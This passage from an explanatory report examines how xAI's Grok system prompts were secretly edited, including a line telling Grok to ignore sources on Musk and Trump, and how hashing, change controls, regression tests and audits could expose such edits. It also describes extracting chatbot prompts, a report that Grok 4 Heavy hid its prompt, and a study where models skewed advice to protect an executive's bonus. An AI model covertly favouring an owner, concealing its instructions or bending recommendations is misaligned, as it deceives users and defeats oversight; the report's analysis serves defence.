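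### How xAI could close the gap

Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. The tool that releases the prompt to the live service would post the same text on GitHub at the same time. If such a tool had been in place in May 2025, and the edit had gone through it, the instruction about South Africa would have been public more than six hours before Aric Toler drew attention to the replies, and anyone subscribed to the repository's alerts could have seen it.

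The release tool might have missed the May edit, because xAI said the editor had circumvented its process, and someone who writes directly to a database may never use the tool. In July, by xAI's account, the software added the old instructions outside the reviewed prompt, so a tool that copied only the prompt file would have published a version without them while Grok was praising Hitler. To catch both cases, xAI would have to record the text just before the model receives it and publish the fixed parts of that record.

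A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, could give outsiders their own check. It is a short string that a program computes from a text. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, however long the text is. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and as far as is publicly known, nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash as the first.

Suppose the bot's published prompt has ten instructions and the live one has an eleventh. With each reply, the service attaches a fingerprint of the fixed text that the model received. A user who runs the published file through the same fingerprinting program gets a different string and knows that the two texts differ. To learn the eleventh instruction, someone would still have to get Grok to reveal it or press xAI to disclose it, but xAI could no longer claim that the published prompt was the live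 one.

The check would still depend on xAI's honesty, since xAI's own computers would produce the fingerprint. xAI could attach the public file's fingerprint even if the model had received different text. An auditor with access to the servers could rule this out, and so could processors that sign a statement of which software they are running, provided that outsiders could inspect that software. Either would take xAI far more work than automatic posting. The fingerprint would also have to leave out the parts of the text that change with every request, including the user's question and, on the @grok bot, the "post analysis". The check would not detect a bad instruction in the prompt used to write that analysis unless xAI fingerprinted that prompt too.

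Even a perfect record of the prompt text would not let outsiders examine the model itself. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that if a small change to the prompt was enough to set off the July failure, xAI's approach to safety must be much looser than other developers'. The record also would not show who had approved a line, or why.

Outsiders could check more of another xAI product, Grok Build, a tool that writes and edits software on the user's own computer. In July 2026, users discovered that it could upload everything in the folder where they ran it. One reported that it had uploaded a password database, documents and photos. xAI disabled the feature, Musk promised to delete the data, and the company then published the entire program, 844,530 lines of code, with its system prompts. People can build and run the program themselves, so they can see exactly what text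 leaves their machine. They can't see what xAI's servers add to it, although the company says users can connect the tool to a model of their own. As in May 2025, xAI published after an outcry and in a single commit, so Willison could not trace how the code had developed.

### Whether Grok 4 Heavy hid its prompt

Outsiders can also check the prompt on GitHub without xAI's help by getting Grok to recite its instructions, as users did in February, and comparing the two. People extracted chatbot prompts this way well before xAI published any. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* mentions that users had got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal that it had been instructed to keep its internal alias, Sydney, secret. The recited text is probably genuine if several people get the same text using different tricks.

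In July 2025, xAI briefly appeared to have blocked this check on its most expensive product, Grok 4 Heavy, which spends longer on each question than ordinary Grok 4 and was then available only to people paying $300 a month. Jeremy Howard passed on an anonymous subscriber's report that Grok 4 Heavy, when asked for its system prompt, ran for more than a minute and a half and then returned a message that it was unable to show it. When the subscriber asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, the reply was yes. At other times Grok reportedly began to print parts of the prompt before something cut it off.

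Willison published the report on July 12 and then added two corrections. In the first, he said a display fault might be the cause. Grok's prompt apparently contained XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets, and a web page can mistake these for its own formatting and fail to show the text properly. The user @0xSMW had asked Grok 4 Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores and received what looked like a system prompt. If it was the real one, Grok 4 Heavy had no effective ban on revealing it.

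In a second correction, Willison cast doubt on his first, saying that Grok 4 Heavy might have searched the web, found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4 and printed that instead. He concluded that it was "impossible to tell for sure" because xAI disclosed so little about how Grok 4 Heavy produced its answers.

The report therefore remains unproven. Grok's "yes" adds little, since a chatbot may simply agree when asked a leading question about its own instructions. The second correction also shows that publishing the prompts made such recitals weaker evidence. Before May 2025, Grok could not look up an official copy of its prompt, so a convincing recital probably came from the prompt it was running on. Once the prompts were on GitHub, a chatbot with a search tool could recite the published version while running on a different one, and the match would falsely reassure anyone who compared them.

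Willison found the report notable because Babuschkin had defended unprotected prompts in February, in the post that was gone from X by July. Willison relied on a screenshot that Howard had taken. The reason for the deletion is unknown. The deletion isn't good evidence of a change in policy, because three days later xAI was posting its latest prompt fixes on GitHub "for transparency". Fortune (2025) also quotes Babuschkin as saying in February that he was "glad we're keeping the prompts open". But the deletion removed the clearest statement of the principle from X, where xAI's critics would have looked for it.

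### Replaying the old prompts

Publishing the prompts was most useful to people who wanted to measure a prompt's effect. In September 2025 The New York Times published *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, a study that drew on thousands of Grok's answers, according to New England Public Media (2025). Using the API, Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Before each round they gave the model one of the system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. Because the questions stayed the same, they could estimate how far each new prompt moved the answers.

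The Decoder describes how Grok answered a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Grok also said there were "potentially infinite" genders under the July 8 prompt, but under the July 11 prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

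The overall result was more mixed than those examples. According to the main finding, quoted by FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Of the 41 questions, then, at least 21 moved right and roughly 14 moved left, leaving only a handful unchanged.

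The shift to the right was also uneven. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the MechaHitler episode moved the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. This may partly explain the contrast between the two answers on gender, because July 8 was the day xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line. According to The Decoder, on July 15 xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims.

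The Times also tested a version that The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", which xAI sold to businesses without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder took this as proof that xAI's deliberate choices had caused the public Grok's slant. The comparison supports the view that the prompt caused much of the slant. It also suggests that xAI's training up to then had not made the underlying model unusually conservative, which fits Musk's complaint in July that the problem lay in the foundation model.

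Nobody could have run this experiment in February, when outsiders had only fragments of Grok's instructions. But the Times could replay only the prompts xAI had published, so its series begins on May 16, two days after the South Africa edit, and includes neither of the unauthorized edits. It also lacks the eleven lines that xAI blamed for the July failure, so the replay for July 8 can't recreate what the bot received that morning.

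A replay differs from the live service in other ways. On X, Grok's input included a post, a thread and search results, while a survey question is given without any of these. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, so an old prompt on a newer model would not necessarily produce the answers that users had seen at the time. The API may also have added text, if xAI was already inserting its prefix prompts by then. The study's counts show how many answers moved in each direction but not how far, so a slight change of emphasis on taxes could count as much as a reversal on violence. The study is still the best evidence available on the narrower question of whether the wording of the published prompts changed Grok's politics.

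It is harder to connect those changes to Musk. The Times story reports that Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization changed a day after Musk objected to it. New England Public Media notes that the new answer, low fertility rates, matches his position. heise online reports other cases in which Grok seemed to adopt Musk's wording soon after he promised fixes. The speed of the changes suggests an edited prompt rather than retraining. Chance could explain one changed answer, but it is a poor explanation for a series of changes that all followed Musk's complaints.

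### Other developers

Despite these gaps, outsiders could examine Grok's instructions more closely than those of most other chatbots. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute compared nine developers and found no openness about deployed system prompts at seven of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Only Anthropic and xAI published theirs. The Verge had named the same two in May 2025 among the companies it checked.

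For full transparency, the institute says a company should release the exact prompts it deploys, keep a version history, and explain how and why it made its main design decisions. Neither company does all of this. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, nine months before xAI began, and keeps a log of changes. The institute lists 25 entries in that log across 13 models, up to Opus 4.7, the newest model it assessed. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its API, and Willison found that the published text also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools.

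xAI's collection is broader in one respect, because it includes the prefix prompts for its API. It is much less current. The institute was assessing Grok 4.1, but its list of xAI's files names only Grok 3 and Grok 4, and it still credits the company with releasing prompts "regularly" beside a last update from December 2025. That description was fair in November 2025, but by the following June it was out of date. In spring 2026 Willison went further the other way and called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. He may have overlooked xAI, or he may no longer have counted files that had not changed for months.

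Publishing prompts did little to raise xAI's overall rating. The institute's panel gave xAI an F overall and a D for information sharing, a category that includes nine measures besides prompt publication. Anthropic got a C+ overall and a B+ for information sharing. The grades are partly a matter of judgment, since the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and its reviewers set their own weights. It is easier to check which companies publish their prompts.

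The seven that publish nothing may have ordinary reasons. A public prompt shows would-be manipulators which rules they have to get around, and it lets rivals copy wording that took months to write. A company could avoid both problems by showing the prompt to a regulator instead. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, provides for this in Measure 7.1, which commits a company to include the system prompt in its report on each model to the EU's AI Office. xAI has signed the chapter that contains this measure, as have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral, while Meta declined. A regulator could compare the prompt in that report with the one on GitHub, but to find an edit like the one of May 14, it would also need to know which prompt the live service was using that day.

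## Insider access: which controls would have stopped the edits

Companies were guarding live systems against their own staff long before chatbots existed. The standard American reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies have to follow it, and private companies often borrow from it. NIST did not write it for chatbots, but its configuration rules also suit system prompts.

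### The standard safeguards

Under CM-3, the control on configuration changes, an organization first decides which kinds of change it will control, a step that is easy to skip. It must then review each such change, approve or reject it, and keep a record. If a company includes program code but forgets prompts, an employee who edits a prompt without review breaks no rule. The July failure suggests that the controlled changes should also include changes to any code that can add text to the prompt.

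Several NIST controls limit what one person can do. Least privilege gives each account only the access its user's work requires, so an engineer who builds the phone app can't save a new prompt. CM-5 applies the same idea to changes, and one of its optional additions requires regular reviews of who can alter live systems. Separation of duties, AC-5, divides a sensitive task so that nobody can finish it alone. For example, one person writes a line of the prompt and another releases it. Under a stricter version called dual authorization, the system blocks a change until two qualified people have approved it.

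A tamper-evident log records who changed what and when, and reveals any later alteration of the record. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. The log can't stop an edit, but a program can compare the live prompt with the last approved version and raise an alarm if they differ.

The other safeguards are automated tests, release to a small share of traffic, output monitoring and fast rollback. They catch a bad change by its effects or limit the damage. In August 2025, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues measured about 42,000 calls to the @grok bot an hour. At that rate, releasing a change to 1% of traffic would have affected about 420 posts in the first hour, enough to expose an obvious fault while nearly everyone else got ordinary answers.

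The table shows how these safeguards would have affected the two unauthorized edits, based on what xAI and reporters disclosed. "Prevented" means the edit would not have reached users.

| Safeguard | February: ignore sources on Musk and Trump | May: "white genocide" |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Unknown. xAI did not give the employee's role, which may have required access to prompts. | Unknown. xAI has not said who made the edit or what access that person needed. |
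| Separation of duties | No effect. By The Decoder's account, other people reviewed the update and missed the line. | Unknown. xAI has not said whether one person both wrote and released the text. |
| Approval enforced by the system | No effect. Reviewers apparently approved the update. | Prevented, if the editor skipped review. No effect if a colleague approved the text unread. |
| Tamper-evident log | No effect. Babuschkin could describe the editor on the day the line became public. | Detected sooner, if unapproved text set off an alarm and someone was on duty. |
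| Automated tests | Unknown. Only questions about Musk, Trump and misinformation were likely to show a change. | Detected sooner. Replies about baseball and a puppy brought up South Africa. |
| Release to a small share of traffic | Unknown. The answers looked ordinary, and nobody measured how much the line changed them. | Unknown. The editor may have avoided the normal release process as well as the review. |
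| Output monitoring | Unknown. An answer that leaves out a source looks normal. | Detected sooner. The edit was live for more than six hours before Toler's post. |
| Fast rollback | No effect. xAI plausibly reversed the edit within hours of the first reports. | Unknown. xAI did not say when it noticed the edit or reversed it. |

No safeguard would have been certain to stop the February edit, because the reviewers apparently missed the line, and a second or third reviewer might have missed it too. Requiring someone to examine the line would have been more useful than adding reviewers. A simple program could search every proposed prompt for the names of the company's owner, its executives and leading politicians, and hold the change until a senior reviewer had written down a reason for it. That search would have flagged the February line, which named both Musk and Trump.

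In May, an enforced approval requirement would have stopped an editor who saved the text without asking anyone, but it would not have helped if a manager had told the reviewers to let the text through.

### Asking 100 unrelated questions

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. For the May edit, xAI could have used a fixed list of 100 questions unrelated to South Africa, such as the height of a mountain or the score of a baseball game. A few should be as short as "is this true?" under a picture of a pet, because people use Grok that way. The list should leave out questions such as where Musk was born, since a correct answer mentions the country.

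A program would send the questions through the same code that handles real posts and count the answers containing "South Africa", "Boer" or "farm attacks". The count should be zero or close to it under the old prompt. xAI might then hold any release with a count of three or more until a person has read the answers.

If a share *p* of answers goes wrong, and each answer is independent, the chance that a 100-question test misses the fault is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is about 1 in 38,000 if the fault affects 10% of answers, about 5% if it affects 3%, and about 37% if it affects 1%, so catching a rare fault takes a longer list of questions. Nobody outside xAI knows what share of answers went wrong in May. Gizmodo's reporter got one off-topic reply from three questions, which is far too few for an estimate but suggests that the fault was not rare.

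Running the test only before a release might not have helped, since the editor may have bypassed the release process too. xAI could also have run it on the live service every ten minutes, which would not have depended on the editor's cooperation and could have raised the alarm within minutes. The company may already have had most of the tools. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight for Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer suing over his dismissal, says he led the creation of an internal platform called Nebula, which researchers used to inspect models' behavior and monitor their results across tests. The complaint does not say whether Nebula was running by May 2025 or whether anyone used it to check prompts.

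Counting how often Grok's answers mention one subject would detect only changes involving that subject. In July, the count would have stayed at zero while Grok praised Hitler. A broader test would compare each batch of answers with those given under the previous prompt and report any subject that had suddenly become common.

Detecting an edit like February's requires a different kind of question. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a proposal for research on AI systems that covertly favor a person or organization, recommends testing models in situations where the interests of likely beneficiaries are at stake and comparing the results with matched controls. For Grok, that could mean asking who spreads misinformation and supplying equal numbers of critical reports about Musk and several other public figures. If Grok cites the reports about the others but omits those about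 Musk, something is biasing its answers. This test would work even if the instruction named nobody or the bias came from training.

Whoever writes the prompts should not control these tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue insider could corrupt the AI-based evaluators a developer relies on. Separation of duties therefore has to cover the test questions, the scoring program and the alarm, as well as the prompt.

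### Three kinds of insider

If Babuschkin described the February case correctly, the employee was careless and would not have resisted controls. Having to write down on a form what the line was for and who had agreed to it might have been enough to make the employee or a reviewer stop and think.

According to xAI, the person who edited the prompt in May evaded review. Reminders and training do little about such a person, who probably knows the rule already. Limited access, enforced approval and alarms matter much more. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden triggers in AI models, notes that insiders already have legitimate access and don't need to break in the way outsiders do. It cites a news report that an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of models through unauthorized code changes, which suggests that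 even junior employees can do serious harm.

Research on insiders tends to assume that they are hostile. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against tampering, lists their motives as ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance. But the employee who made the February edit was reportedly trying to help, and a similar wish is the most likely explanation for the May edit, though ideology could also explain it. Screening staff for grudges and foreign contacts would probably have missed both cases. Eagerness to please the boss might have been a better warning sign, but employers are unlikely to treat it as one.

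This work applies less easily to an executive or owner who orders an edit. *AI Integrity* describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise, and as at risk of criminal prosecution. An owner can draw on everyone's access and usually commits no crime by changing the company's own product.

The safeguards in the table could all work and still let through an edit the owner wanted, because they check whether staff act within the company's wishes, and the owner decides what those wishes are. If Musk had asked for the February line in a meeting, an engineer whose job includes prompts could have written it, and two colleagues could have approved it. When a test flagged that Grok no longer cited certain reports, someone could have changed the expected answers to match. The log would then have recorded an approved change.

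Automating the review would not necessarily make it independent. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading AI models in 5,757 trials, asking them to recommend investments for a fictional company that would cost money immediately and pay off later. The models had access to a document showing that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target, and the experimenters varied whether the company was on course to reach it. The models adjusted their recommendations to protect the bonus. Recommending investments for a fictional company is different from reviewing a real system prompt, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a model that reports to the owner to reject a line the owner wants.

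### xAI's written controls since the edits

xAI has published three versions of its safety policy since the edits. None contains a rule on who may change a system prompt or who must approve the change.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, deals mainly with malicious use, such as help with weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. Yet prompts appear in it as a safeguard. xAI uses them to enforce its policy of refusing dangerous requests, and also to instruct its models not to deceive or deliberately mislead users. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore weaken some of the company's own safety measures. This alone would justify strict controls, whatever one thinks of Grok's politics.

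The document describes xAI as monitoring Grok's public replies on X and "rapidly responding" to risks. xAI wrote this six weeks after its slow response to the July failure. Under the policy, xAI could also deploy a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and that the policy reduced risk very little. The test is also a poor guard against edits like February's, because a model that never sees the hostile sources can give a one-sided answer without contradicting the information available to it.

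xAI wrote the next version, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), to comply with a new California law on advanced AI and released it on December 30. It added role-based access controls, which tie permissions to a person's job, and made the company's "risk owners" responsible for periodic audits. But xAI listed the access controls among its defenses against the theft of model information. The law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, far more harm than the 2025 edits caused.

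*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, reports that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. Regulators can use a framework to enforce only what the company has promised in it, and xAI's framework promises nothing about prompt edits. xAI's May 2025 pledge that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" is still in a post on X and not in the framework.

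xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, comes closer. xAI now names insiders among the threats that its security must address and commits itself to least privilege and regular reviews of access. It also says that it bases its security on NIST 800-171, a shorter relative of SP 800-53 for contractors that hold sensitive government information. That standard does require companies to review configuration changes and restrict who can make them. If xAI applies it to the system that stores Grok's prompts, an edit like the one in May should be much harder. xAI does not say so. It writes about model weights, personal data and user content, and mentions prompts only as a way to make models refuse.

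xAI also reports having SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These can include controls on changes, but the company chooses which systems the accountant looks at, and xAI did not disclose whether the service behind the @grok bot was among them.

The Future of Life Institute lowered xAI from fourth to seventh in its summer 2026 ranking of AI developers. It stopped collecting evidence before the latest framework took effect, so the ranking does not reflect these additions.

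### What the owner is entitled to decide

Many people would object that an owner who shapes a chatbot's views is doing nothing wrong. Newspapers have editorial lines, and their owners often choose the editor. Every chatbot reflects its maker's judgments, since somebody has to decide how it handles abortion, taxes or war. An owner who answers to courts and customers arguably has a better claim to make those decisions than an anonymous engineer. On this view, the real scandal in May was that an employee took over a decision that belonged to the company. Letting employees veto whatever politics they disliked would not obviously be an improvement either.

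Most of this is right, and it covers much of what xAI did in July 2025, when it published an instruction for Grok to make politically incorrect claims. People could read the new policy, criticize it and switch to another chatbot.

The argument is much weaker when the owner hides the steering. Someone who buys a newspaper known to be conservative can allow for its slant, but someone who asks Grok who spreads misinformation can't allow for reports that Grok has silently discarded, least of all when the company advertises it as "maximally truth-seeking". xAI could easily have tested whether the February instruction was legitimate by asking whether it would print the line under every answer it affected.

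*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that regulation, competition and public scrutiny may address loyalties that a company documents openly, but it calls for technical defenses against hidden ones because none of these works on them. It counts a model as secretly loyal if its output advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a state or "an executive at an AI company", and nobody has disclosed this to users or auditors.

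The February line fits that definition quite well, because an employee deliberately made Grok favor two men without telling users. The definition applies even if the men didn't know. The case was crude, since a user could expose it by asking Grok for its instructions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's opinions as an illustration, but that fits less well. The definition requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose, and xAI said that this behavior was unintended.

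*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes the integrity of an AI system as ensuring that nobody can make unauthorized or secret edits to its weights, training data or training infrastructure, which leaves out prompts. Neither of the 2025 edits required changing any of these, so a company that protected only the training process would still have been vulnerable to prompt edits, which are easier to make.

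### What might restrain an owner

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that AI companies adopt "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Zero trust means that the system checks every request, regardless of the requester's rank. The proposal is about the training process, but it suits prompts equally well. Under such a rule, Musk, who says he has worked on Grok's prompt himself, could still propose a line, but he would need a colleague's approval to deploy it, and the log would show who proposed it.

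He could still order the colleague to approve. The rule would let more people see the order, which may discourage some requests, but those people all work for him, so stronger restraints have to come from outside his chain of command.

An outside auditor is one possible control, but its value depends on what the auditor can examine. An auditor who checks only whether each change was approved would pass an edit that the owner ordered. One who can question the model but not see its instructions may also miss a hidden bias. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that this happened with models trained to favor a chosen party in narrow circumstances. Prompts are easier to audit than trained behavior because the auditor can read the text that the live service receives. The contract would have to give the auditor access without notice and the right to publish. It should also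 keep Musk from ending the arrangement as soon as a report embarrassed him.

The board of SpaceX, xAI's owner, is unlikely to overrule Musk, although a board can normally overrule a chief executive. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock market listing in June, names him as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and its ordinary shares carry one. Holders of Class B shares elect a majority of the board, and Musk controls that class, so he can choose most of the directors who would have to restrain him. He also chooses the rest as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

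This makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, and it told investors that it would use some of the exemptions this allows. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, but it still needs an independent audit committee. That committee could ask who can change Grok's prompt, but its main job is overseeing the accounts. Directors also owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they would have good reason to act if hidden steering could lead to lawsuits or lost sales, and much less if it only misled users.

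Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to Musk and the board about the governance provisions in a letter titled *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Former OpenAI employees also wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI and criticized its safety record, according to press coverage on the website of Encode, an AI policy group.

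Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, and outsiders can complain if they don't. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports one such complaint from SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock. SOC told the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had failed to disclose both the departure of most of xAI's cofounders between February and late March and a post in which Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC was worried about the value of the business, but the departures also matter for change control, because a review process that depends on particular people's habits may lapse when they leave.

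Investors need to know what affects the share price, and a company that has just raised $75 billion can easily regard one line in a prompt as too small to mention. Consumer law is a closer fit because it concerns whether a company misled its customers about the product. A duty to disclose instructions that are political or protect the owner would fit better still, since it would let owners set Grok's views but not in secret.

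All these restraints depend on someone outside the company learning what happened. If the only record is internal, that will often require an employee who is willing to talk.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. In December 2024 he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a cofounder. The law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed his complaint in a California court on June 9, 2026, accusing xAI and SpaceX of unlawful retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment, according to a Reuters story published in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). What follows are allegations from Kim's side of the dispute, in which he is seeking damages.

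Kim says he repeatedly warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In June 2025 he began studying its political bias and its treatment of racial groups with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. He first got a research team leader's support, which he thought necessary because the subject was so sensitive at the company. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and resisted safeguards for Grok 4 before its release. In August, Kim sent the legal department a report on discrimination in the model, and later presented his findings to Musk.

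Ba dismissed Kim on September 15, shortly before Kim and Hendrycks were due to give a demonstration. In its policy of August 20, xAI had promised that employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy "with protections from retaliation". Kim had complained openly, and mostly about other things, so his case does not directly test that promise. But if his account is true, his dismissal was a discouraging example for anyone at xAI who was thinking of reporting an improper edit.

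The complaint mainly blames Ba. It describes Musk as someone who "expected xAI to follow the law" and do proper safety testing, and it accuses Ba of ignoring his directives. It alleges that Ba once misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. Three days before the dismissal, Musk supposedly told Kim that Ba could not name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models.

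In Kim's telling, a senior manager blocked the controls, and Musk, the owner, was the one who could overrule him. Rules that bind executives would therefore be useful even at a company whose owner wanted good controls. Kim's favorable description of Musk may also serve his case, since it presents his complaints about Ba as an effort to carry out Musk's wishes. The description is not entirely favorable, however. Kim wrote to Musk on the night of his dismissal to ask for his job back, and says Musk did not respond. He also alleges that Musk's stated goal was for the models to reject whatever Musk considered "woke".

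The complaint does not mention the February or May edits, so it isn't evidence of who made them. It attributes the July failure to "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models, whereas xAI had blamed an accidental code change. Kim was at the company at the time and may know more than the complaint includes, but the complaint doesn't identify the instructions or their author, or explain how a fix for Grok 4 affected the bot a day before that model's launch.

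The California whistleblower statute that Kim relies on in his case protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. His lawyers point to rules on weapons, discrimination and consumer protection. If the owner told an engineer to add a flattering line to the prompt, the engineer would have to find a law that the line broke to be protected for reporting it. The closest fit in the complaint is the claim that xAI misrepresented Grok to consumers as unbiased and accurate. If a court accepted that argument, secret political steering might count as a violation that employees could report with legal protection.

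xAI's own promise has become weaker. The August and December 2025 policies both offered anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The version of June 30, 2026, three weeks after Kim sued, mentions "employee escalation" and possible anonymous channels but no longer promises that protection. Nothing shows that the lawsuit prompted the change, and employees keep whatever rights the law gives them.

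Kim, who now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, repeated his main allegations to the New York City Council on October 16, 2026. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that he also claimed the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. When council members asked about his dismissal, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government relations at SpaceX, answered, "I do not know about that incident." Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Kang reports no evidence for that accusation, and a lobbyist may not know why another part of the company fired an engineer.
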